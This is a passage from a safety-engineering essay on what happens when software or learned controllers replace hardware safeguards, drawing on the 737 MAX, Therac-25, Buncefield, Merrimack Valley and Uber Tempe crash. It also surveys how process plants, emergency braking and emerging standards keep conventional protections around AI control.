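MCAS read the nose's angle to the airflow from one sensor at a time. On the Indonesian flight, Lion Air 610, that sensor was miscalibrated and read too high. The pilots could stop each nose-down command with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS could act again about five seconds after they let go. In the last minute of the flight recording, the trim indicator fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 (lower numbers mean more nose-down), while the first officer's pull on the column rose to 93 pounds (about 42 kg). On an earlier 737, pulling back on the column would have interrupted automatic nose-down commands.

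Boeing had changed a second protection, the two cutout switches beside the pilots that could disconnect the stabiliser motor. On the previous generation of 737s, one switch cut off only the automatic commands, so the pilots could still use electric trim. On the MAX, either switch cut off both, and the pilots could then trim only by turning a wheel by hand. According to HeraldNet's *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, the FAA's list of differences between the models recorded only that the switches' labels had changed.

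Regulators from several countries reviewed the aircraft's approval and found that the hand wheel becomes harder to turn as speed rises and as the stabiliser moves further out of balance (Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). A crew that cut power to the electric trim before correcting the imbalance could therefore find the wheel, its remaining fallback, very difficult to turn.

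The switches could still save an aircraft. On the flight before the crash, the same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault, and the captain landed safely after using the switches to stop the stabiliser's movements. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) recounts that he reported only the warnings on his displays, not the stabiliser's movements or his use of the switches. The maintenance engineer therefore had no way to know how serious the fault was, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

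### Why the old protections seemed unnecessary

AECL replaced hardware interlocks with software on the Therac-25 because of cost and trust in software. Leveson and Turner describe companies deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense, or relying on software more than on hardware. When a clinic in Vancouver fitted an interlock to its own machine, AECL called it redundant. AECL also reused routines that had years of use on its earlier machines, but left out the interlocks. The Therac-20's clean safety record had depended on both, because its interlocks stopped the beam whenever the editing error occurred.

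The safety argument for the 737 MAX relied on pilots instead of the cutout. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the design assumed pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would travel only about 1.1 degrees in that time, which pilots should be able to handle. The review found no studies that supported the 4-second figure. It came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. A single MCAS command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds, and MCAS could then repeat the command.

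Boeing showed that the aircraft was controllable with the stabiliser 0.6 degrees out of place, which is how far it moves in 3 seconds at the slower rate of the pilots' electric trim. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on the engineering blog Satcom Guru, argues that such a small figure made sense only while the column cutout could stop the movement. This is commentary, not an official finding, but it fits the new design, which bypassed the cutout that an old assumption about pilots had depended on.

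Boeing's probability estimates had a weakness similar to AECL's. The probability of a "hazardous" MCAS failure could be no more than 1 in 10 million. In its safety assessment, Boeing counted a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range toward this limit, so the probability of the system itself failing could be as high as 1 in 10,000. The reviewers said this was not standard practice. It also gave little protection on the accident flights, because a false sensor reading could set off MCAS in an ordinary climb.

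Not everyone involved knew about the removals. AECL's designers knew which interlocks they had left out, but an operator testified that her training had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained code from the Therac-20. Boeing's engineers knew they had changed the column switching, but the company removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, so pilots had little chance of learning about it.

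The FAA had heard of MCAS, but the details reached separate groups in separate documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) summarises a US inspector general's findings that the FAA did not review MCAS in detail because Boeing had said it would rarely activate, and that Boeing made it more powerful in 2016. House investigators found that Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system to avoid closer scrutiny and more pilot training, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

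Even full disclosure might not have been enough under the rules of the time. A manufacturer that modified an approved aircraft had to examine the change and whatever the change affected. The airflow sensor was unchanged and MCAS did not affect it, so the rules did not require examining it, even though it could now cause MCAS to push the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also examine parts that affect the change. A team that replaces a controller can likewise examine every old sensor, switch and habit that the new one will depend on.

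The Therac-25 got back much of the independent hardware that AECL had left out, whereas the 737 MAX was fixed mostly with software. The FAA (2022) listed safety issues that included the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Boeing's redesigned software compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and leaves the pilot able to control the nose with the column alone. This last limit restores much of what the cutout had provided. The 737 MAX is therefore better evidence for hard limits and a second source of information than for physical devices.

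### Harmless removals leave no accident report

Accident investigations are good at establishing how one event led to another. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records, and Lion Air's flight recorder logged each trim movement. There is less evidence about the Therac-25 accidents. *Medical Devices*, a later book version of Leveson and Turner's account, notes that no official body investigated them, and nobody knows which software errors caused the first three.

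A more serious problem is that people study these cases because they ended in harm. In 1993, Leveson and Turner wrote that software was already replacing hardware protections in airliners, nuclear plants and weapons, but nobody has counted how many of those replacements caused no trouble. Without that count, the two accident reports can't show how risky it is to remove an interlock. Removing one is reckless if the two disasters came from 20 removals, but if they came from 20,000, the risk is much smaller and may sometimes be worth taking.

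The missing cases would not all show that removing interlocks was safe. An audit that Leveson and Turner cite found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. The FDA apparently learned of the first Therac-25 overdose almost a year after it happened, and only after the Tyler accidents.

The same software error that killed patients on the Therac-25 blew a fuse on the Therac-20, which still had hardware interlocks, and hurt nobody. The two machines differed in other ways too, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the interlocks' effect is easy to see. It is harder to say how much the lost cutout contributed to the Lion Air 737 MAX crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Removing any of several others might also have prevented the crash.

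Accident records also don't reveal hazards that have not yet caused an accident. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* describes a combination of faults that engineers found in simulation and that could make the stabiliser run away. The combination had never occurred in 200 million flight hours on any 737, but Boeing changed the software anyway. A record that long is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with one occurrence every 67 million hours, while airliner designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion hours.

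Some of the lessons depend only on how the safeguards were arranged, so they should also apply to learned controllers. If one system both gives the dangerous command and checks it, a single fault can harm the patient or passenger, whether it comes from a programming error or a badly trained model. A saturated detector will show a low dose to a neural network just as it did to the operator in Tyler. A controller's good safety record with interlocks in place is not evidence that it will be safe without them.

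Conflicts like the one between MCAS and the cutout may be especially common with learned controllers, because companies often buy these controllers to operate in ways the old rules forbade. An interlock that blocks the new behaviour will look like an obstacle. Engineers may have good reason to change it, but first they need to work out which harm it prevented and put another limit in its place.

Engineers need evidence from learned systems to estimate how often a learned controller would need its safeguards and how often an old interlock would block a sound decision. They can't get these estimates from accidents involving ordinary software, such as the Therac-25 overdoses and Knight Capital's 2012 trading losses. The Therac-25's editing fault appeared whenever someone pressed the right keys quickly enough, so engineers could reproduce it, correct it and test the correction. A learned controller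 may fail on scattered inputs with no single line of code to blame, and retraining it may create new failures. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is closer evidence because the car used learned perception.

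## What should stay in place when a learned controller runs a plant?

Process plants offer some of this evidence because a few already run partly under learned control. Their engineers also arrange safeguards in well-defined layers, which makes it easier to see what a learned controller replaces and what stays in place.

### The layers around a controller

A vessel might normally run at 5 bar. The ordinary control system reads the pressure and adjusts a feed valve to hold it there. At 7 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator has a few minutes to find the cause and cut the feed. At 9 bar a safety instrumented system, with its own sensor, logic and valve, shuts off the feed automatically. At 10 bar a spring-loaded relief valve opens and sends gas to a flare. If liquid escapes anyway, a wall around the vessel, called a bund, stops it from spreading.

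A learned controller normally replaces only the ordinary control system, but it can weaken the other layers even if no one changes them. The alarms often run on the control system's computer, so they may disappear when it is replaced. Operators who no longer adjust the valve get out of practice. If the model holds the pressure closer to 9 bar because the yield is better there, the safety system has to act more often and accidents become more frequent. A relief valve sized for the old operating range may be too small if the vessel now runs hotter or fuller.

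IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires companies to keep the safety system separate enough that a fault in ordinary control cannot compromise it. Control failures are among the most common reasons a safety system is needed. If the control and safety systems share a valve and it sticks open, that one fault causes the overpressure and prevents the safety system from responding to it.

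Engineers also change control systems often, to tune them or to make a new product, and every change to equipment shared with the safety function could damage that function. This concern is greater for learned controllers because retraining a model can change how it responds to everything, while editing one conventional control loop usually affects only that loop.

Like the Buncefield guidance, the standard lets a company claim that ordinary control reduces a risk by at most a factor of ten. To claim more, the company has to build and maintain the system under the much stricter rules for safety systems. Many control systems probably do better, but this is hard to prove. To show from operating experience, with 95% confidence, that the rate of dangerous failures is even as low as one per 100,000 hours, a company would need about 34 years of operation without any. Strictly, it would have to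 start again each time it retrained the model.

### A stuck gauge and a missing padlock at Buncefield

Safeguards can also fail while still in place. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The tank's equipment did not use machine learning. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of what caused the accident, describes two protections against overfilling. An automatic gauge displayed the level in the control room and could set off three alarms as the tank filled. If the petrol rose higher still, an independent switch was supposed to close the pipeline valves and sound a final alarm.

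At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. All three alarms used its reading, which stayed below their set points, so none could sound. The petrol reached the top of the tank at 5:37, and the independent switch did not act either. A vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded shortly after 6:00, by which time more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people and killed nobody, but the toll might have been much worse on a working day.

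The switch had failed because its padlock was missing. Technicians moved a lever to test the switch, and the padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The supplier had not explained this to the installer, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After each test, technicians therefore left the lever either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it.

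The gauge had stuck intermittently since a service in August, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractor responded effectively. Control room staff had also come to rely on the alarms when filling tanks, so a backup had become part of normal operation. Similarly, a learned controller may learn to run up to the limit and let the safety system stop it if its training rewards throughput and does not penalise trips.

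The bund and drains, which should have contained the spill, failed too. Fuel and firefighting liquids leaked into the groundwater. The COMAH Competent Authority blames poor design and maintenance for both failures.

For two and a half hours, the gauge showed a constant level while the pipeline kept delivering petrol. A simple rule comparing the level with the incoming flow could have raised an alarm without machine learning. But the rule would have needed reliable flow figures, and staff had little control over the flow rate or timing of deliveries from two of the site's three pipelines.

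### Two regulators on one pipe in the Merrimack Valley

In another accident that did not involve machine learning, high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network that supplied homes in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, on 13 September 2018. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed an 18-year-old man and sent 22 people to hospital.

Each station that fed the network had two regulators in series, one main and one backup, to reduce the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5. Both measured the network's pressure through sensing lines, small pipes connected to the gas main. That afternoon, contractors finished replacing an old cast-iron main and cut it off from the network, but one station's sensing lines were still attached to the old main. As the pressure in the disconnected main fell, both regulators opened fully to raise it, and high-pressure gas flowed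 into the network.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tested the regulators after the accident and found that they worked as designed. Each was a backup only if the other broke, but in this accident both received the same false signal. A learned controller that relied on the same sensing lines would probably have opened the valve too.

The station met the federal rules, although an almost identical accident had happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977. The NTSB recommended that the rules require overpressure protection that no single operator error or equipment failure can defeat. High-pressure networks already come close to this. Each customer has a separate regulator with its own overpressure device, so a fault in the main is very unlikely to affect many homes.

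Some accounts of the accident say that the gas company had stopped posting a technician to watch the pressure during such work, but the evidence is disputed. The NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), an early report, said that the company had required a technician until about four years before and had not explained why it phased out the requirement. The NTSB's final report in 2019 was more cautious. One current and one former employee had told investigators that technicians had sometimes done this at least five years earlier, but investigators found no document of such a policy apart from a 2015 notice about digging within 25 feet of a station. The work in 2018 was more than 2,000 feet away. The parent company, NiSource, denied that the practice had ever existed and provided sworn statements from 18 employees.

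Merrimack Valley is therefore not a proven case of a company removing a human safeguard. It shows that such cases are hard to prove, because an informal habit can end without leaving a record.

There is better evidence that a technician would have helped. The company's monitoring centre in Ohio received its first high-pressure alarm at 4:04 p.m. but could not close a valve. It phoned a technician at 4:06, and residents began calling the emergency services at 4:11. Someone reached the station and reduced the flow at about 4:30. A technician already there with a pressure gauge could have acted within minutes.

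Some employees knew in 2016 that the sensing lines needed to move, and one said so in an email. Nobody put it into a work order, and by 2018 nearly all the project's staff had changed. The NTSB did not blame the accident on the delay, because the written plan omitted moving the lines and would have caused the same accident two years earlier.

### What deployed learned controllers kept

In early 2022, a learned controller ran a distillation column for 35 days at a Japanese chemical plant then owned by JSR and now owned by ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control equipment, had trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The controller adjusted valves that operators had set by hand because conventional automatic control did not cope well with the column's changing conditions. In March 2023, Yokogawa announced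 that ENEOS Materials had adopted the controller permanently after about a year of use.

The model sets valves that operators used to set. It did not replace a trip or a relief valve, and the plant's existing control system stayed in service around it. The obvious fallback is for operators to set the valves again, but that will work only if they still practise, since it is no longer part of their daily work.

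Google kept its conventional controls as a fallback when it let machine learning run the cooling in its data centres. In 2016, DeepMind's models only recommended cooling settings, and operators decided whether to use them. In 2018, Google and DeepMind described a system that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a model in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors and chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within the operators' safety constraints. It discarded options it was too uncertain about. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site would return to the conventional rules that had run it before.

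Because the second check runs on site, the local system can still keep the servers cool if the cloud model fails or the connection drops. Keeping the old rules takes little work, but someone has to update them when the cooling equipment changes, or the fallback will no longer match the equipment.

In 2025, Yokogawa reported that several of its learned controllers were working together on gas treatment at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze (2026), in *Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems*, draw on work at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre with particle accelerators, and at nuclear fuel-cycle facilities. In their design, only a deterministic safety layer can enforce limits, and no action reaches the plant without its approval. The model deliberately runs slower than the machine can react, and a simulator tests each proposed action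 first. At first the model only recommends actions, and it gains autonomy only as evidence builds up. Both work for Transmutex, a company that offers such systems, and they describe experience of "deploying and pitching" them, so the paper is better evidence of what careful engineers choose than of how well the design works.

None of these cases shows what would happen without the protections, because nobody removed them. The trials are also too short to show that dangerous failures are rare. Even if nothing dangerous happened in 35 days, the true rate could be as high as about 31 dangerous failures a year, at 95% confidence. A full year without one would still be consistent with as many as three a year. Companies also have more reason to announce a success than a trial they abandoned. It would help if they published how often a limit blocked the model's command, how often a trip acted and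 how often operators took over.

### What current guidance and law require

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for operators of power stations, water works and other critical infrastructure. The agencies advise operators to ensure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds in advance for when it should. They say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings, because such models are not reliable enough and can produce plausible but false information.

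The guidance also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved. This is sensible for a model that suggests a new setting once an hour, but a person can't review a command every few seconds, and CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. For fast processes, an automatic trip has to provide most of the protection, and the person's job is to decide when the model may run. CISA also warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, and suggests training them to check its output against other sensors or their own senses.

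CISA says that as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can move from fixed set points to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. It is safer to add the detector and keep the fixed limits, because the detector can miss a dangerous value that a fixed limit would catch, even though it may well find faults that the limit misses.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, deals with this division of labour in more detail. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and not requirements. It notes that some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety systems. It then sorts the uses of AI into four main levels:

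- **A:** the AI is part of the safety system.
- **B:** engineers use AI only while developing the safety system.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing the demand rate.
- **D:** the AI is so well separated that it has no effect on the safety function.

A learned controller with a separate trip usually belongs at level C rather than level D, because its mistakes create demands on the trip. A table in TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted unchanged, allows a model to keep learning in service only at level D. At level C, a company has to train the model beforehand and keep it fixed. If neither existing nor additional methods can establish a model's safety, the table lists no known way to reduce risk sufficiently except at level D.

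TR 5469 describes two main ways to put conventional protection around a model. A supervisor can keep the model's commands within a safe range, or a monitor can detect trouble and switch to a simpler controller or turn off the power. If the safe range is too narrow, the limiter effectively determines the commands and the model adds no benefit. A monitor that checks each input separately is unlikely to detect a combination of inputs that was missing from the training data. The monitor also has to switch early enough for the simpler controller to recover, and how early depends on how quickly the process changes.

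Binding standards are still being developed. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing ISO/IEC TS 22440, which the British standards body BSI describes as a guide for developers who put AI into safety functions. ISO/IEC deleted the original single-document project in May 2024, but the work continues in separate parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements, including for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC's comment period closed in April 2026.

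IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, is nearing a new edition. The current edition, from 2010, recommends against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. According to the listing for the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), it clarifies how AI fits into the standard's scope. The IEC has also added requirements on common-cause failures to Part 2, which are relevant to using one model to check another. Voting on both parts closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC had registered the final text of Part 3, on software, in June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

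The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning before they are sold. Manufacturers can assess many other products themselves. It is unclear whether the quoted phrase covers a model that stops learning before sale. The regulation also prohibits self-evolving control systems from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space. Because the independent assessment is compulsory for learning systems that perform a *safety function*, manufacturers have a commercial reason to let a model run the machine and keep the safety functions conventional.

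In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published joint principles under which an AI system needs more scrutiny when its failure would have worse consequences or when it does more without people. A model that advises on maintenance schedules would therefore need much less evidence than one that moves control rods. The principles are not regulations, and each country's existing safety rules still apply.

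For the vessel in the earlier example, the accidents and the guidance support keeping the same safeguards. The trip at 9 bar should stay, with its own sensor, valve and connection to the vessel, because two regulators at Merrimack Valley failed because of their sensing lines. The relief valve and the bund should stay too, but an engineer should first check them against the new operating range. At least one alarm should use a different sensor from the controller. Operators should regularly run the vessel without the model. Each test of the trip should end with a check that the technician has put it back in service.

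### When a simple trip cannot detect the hazard

A pressure trip works well because a single measurement indicates the danger. No single measurement does this for a person near an industrial robot. A fence keeps people out, but it also prevents them from working alongside the robot. A laser scanner stops the robot when anything enters a zone, including a forklift or an empty box, and workers who lose time to these unnecessary stops are tempted to bypass it. A light curtain across a conveyor has to let pallets pass without tripping, and a person who enters at the same time may not trip it either.

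A camera with a learned model can distinguish a person from a pallet, and it may recognise someone who is crouching or half hidden. Fixed rules are unlikely to do this well, so this is the best case for a learned safety function. CISA's warning is no reason to rule it out, since a small vision model with one task is very different from a language model. CISA's list of AI uses includes small pre-trained models in local controllers that help keep equipment in a known safe state.

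Such a detector is also easier to test than a trip that acts once in 20 years. People can walk towards a stationary robot thousands of times, so it is practical to attempt the roughly 4,600 failure-free demands needed to support a failure chance below 1 in 1,000. The tests have to resemble real work, with dust, poor light, unusual clothing and people carrying large objects. They also have to vary, because a thousand frames of one person crossing a clean floor add little evidence beyond a single test.

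A detector that misses only 1 approach in 1,000 may still not be enough by itself. If people approach a robot 20 times a day for 250 days a year, the detector will miss five approaches a year. Most of those misses will do no harm if the robot is too slow or too weak to injure anyone, so limits on speed and force are valuable. An emergency stop that doesn't pass through the model is also valuable.

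TR 5469 allows a gradual approach. Level C includes AI that provides extra risk reduction but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A factory can therefore install a learned detector without relying on it, keep the fence or scanner, and record what each misses. If the factory later removes the fence because the detector has performed well, the detector becomes part of the safety system and moves to level A, where it needs much stronger evidence.

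## Should conventional emergency braking stay active when AI drives?

Most new cars have automatic emergency braking, which uses radar, cameras or both to detect an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. Twenty carmakers now fit it to nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) they sell in the US, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. When a learned system takes over driving, its developers must decide whether to leave this factory braking on. Uber's test cars ran with it switched off, and in 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian.

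### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, including cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data:

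1. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software classified her as a vehicle.
2. Over the next four seconds, the label changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each change, the software discarded the positions it had recorded under the old label. Without them it could not work out that she was crossing the road, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.
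3. At 1.5 seconds, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her.
4. At 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and there was no longer room to steer around her. The software recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second.
5. At 0.2 seconds, the suppression ended. The permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.
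6. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. She had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the car gave her no alert when the delay began.

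Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the crash. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left before impact. By a rough calculation, braking within those limits as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

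Learned perception probably explains the unstable labels. The other weaknesses look like ordinary design decisions: the rule for discarding old positions, the braking limits and the failure to allow for people who cross mid-block. Retraining the model might have made the labels steadier without fixing any of these.

### What the factory brakes might have done

Volvo had equipped the car with City Safety, a system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving.

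Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done if it had been on. Its engineers used video from the car to create 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. In the simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations with no response from the operator. In the other three, the car hit the woman at less than 10 mph.

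In the 17 successful cases, the braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear, so the car didn't have to stop completely. City Safety would have warned the operator 1.3 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency. Its brakes would have come on only 0.2 seconds before that point, but without Uber's one-second delay.

However, Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at constant speed. It also assumed that the system would detect her as soon as she was fully within radar range and the camera's view, at 50 metres. These assumptions are generous for a person in dark clothes with a bicycle at night.

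The results are also hard to reconcile with City Safety's listed limits. The system worked for pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car was going 43.8 mph at 1.5 seconds before impact. It could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, which would have left the car going about 14 mph or more, not below 10 mph.

Outside tests give the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran the same model of Volvo at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it. The European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP found that a Volvo with the same generation of equipment could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded only that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, which seems about right.

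The warning might have been as valuable as the brakes. The operator looked up about one second before impact, and a warning at 2.5 seconds could have given her more than twice as long to react.

### Why Uber switched the brakes off, and how it turned them back on

In the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber and Volvo gave two engineering reasons for disabling City Safety, Volvo's emergency braking system, while Uber's system drove. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if City Safety and Uber's system both sent braking commands.

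Uber solved both problems before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority over the brakes in different circumstances. After that, City Safety's warning and braking stayed on while Uber's system drove.

Uber also improved its own software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, and braked even when braking could only soften an impact. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the braking build up four times as quickly. It reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented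 it. This is weaker evidence than a test on situations the engineers had not seen, because Uber knew which crash the software had to prevent.

Uber had also removed one of the two operators from each car. Until autumn 2017, one supervised the driving and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made the recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The second operator's main job had been to collect data, but the role also seems to have been a hidden safeguard, because someone in the passenger seat might have noticed that the driver was watching her phone. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person, made watching the road an official part of the job, and installed cameras to check the driver's attention (a later section covers why human vigilance declines).

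Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, so the missing protections could easily have seemed unnecessary. The NTSB found that switching off City Safety, the factory system, without replacing its full capabilities had "removed a layer of safety redundancy". A developer could therefore reasonably replace the factory system, but only with one that performs at least as well on every hazard the old one covered.

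### How well emergency braking works on real roads

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states.

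People may drive cars with emergency braking more or less than other cars, which would distort a simple count of crashes. PARTS therefore compared the crashes that the system should prevent with crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which should depend much less on the car's own equipment. For every 1,000 crashes in which they were hit from behind, cars with pedestrian braking had about 14 pedestrian crashes and cars without it had about 20, a difference of 26%. After PARTS adjusted for the drivers, the roads and the age and type of the cars, the estimated benefit fell to 9%, so most of the raw difference came from something other than the braking.

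PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to estimate the effect by severity:

| Type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle from behind, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Hitting a vehicle from behind, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| Hitting a vehicle from behind, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
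| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% |

The systems are also improving. They prevented about 46% of rear-end crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. The PARTS data showed only whether a car had the equipment, not whether the driver had left it on, so a system that is left on may prevent a larger share of crashes. But if emergency braking causes some cars to be hit from behind, the method would overstate the benefit.

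Insurance data also suggest that emergency braking has a safety benefit. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of claims for Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that the most basic package, front emergency braking with a collision warning, reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 13%. The fullest package reduced them by 39%, but it included several other features, so that reduction can't all be attributed to emergency braking.

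The evidence is weaker for pedestrians at night. PARTS included too few pedestrian crashes to detect a difference between light and dark. An earlier study, IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall but no benefit at night on roads without streetlights.

Newer cars do better on test tracks. The American Automobile Association tested 2024 and 2025 models at 25 mph with a dummy that crossed at a right angle (AAA, 2025). ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* reports that night-time performance rose from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025. High-visibility clothing helped some systems but made others stop detecting the dummy altogether, which neither pedestrians nor most engineers who rely on the system as a backup would expect.

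Automatic emergency braking has other gaps. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that four 2026 models avoided collisions in standard junction tests, but three of them crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet a stricter federal standard. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models still had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

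### Why the figures may not carry over to an AI driver

All the road data come from cars driven by people. People often hit the car in front because they are distracted or tired, and emergency braking helps because it keeps working when their attention lapses. A learned driver isn't subject to distraction or fatigue, so it should need emergency braking less often for these reasons. The remaining cases may involve darkness, glare or strange objects, which are also hard for emergency braking to handle. If so, factory emergency braking would prevent less than half of a learned driver's rear-end crashes.

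The benefit could also be greater than that. Uber's sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. A system that brakes for an object already in its path needs much less prediction, so it can help with this kind of mistake. None of these studies measured how often emergency braking prevents a crash when a learned system is driving, which would be the best way to settle the question.

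Conventional emergency braking may itself use AI. Older systems could respond to a large metal object on radar, but recognising a pedestrian in a camera image usually takes a model trained on pictures of people. The final step can still be a fixed rule, such as braking fully when a collision is less than 1.4 seconds away. Although partly learned, such a system can be an independent safeguard if it has its own sensors, computer, training pictures and connection to the brakes. A developer should test it together with the driving system in the dark and in bad weather.

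### Three current designs

NVIDIA sells a driving system that runs two sets of software in parallel, and the Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car to use it. An end-to-end model, which learns to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, does the main driving. A "classical safety stack" runs alongside it to keep the car within defined safety limits. Littlewood and Rushby analysed a similar pairing of a complex channel with a simpler one, but the safety stack has to interpret traffic, which makes it far more complex than a pressure switch.

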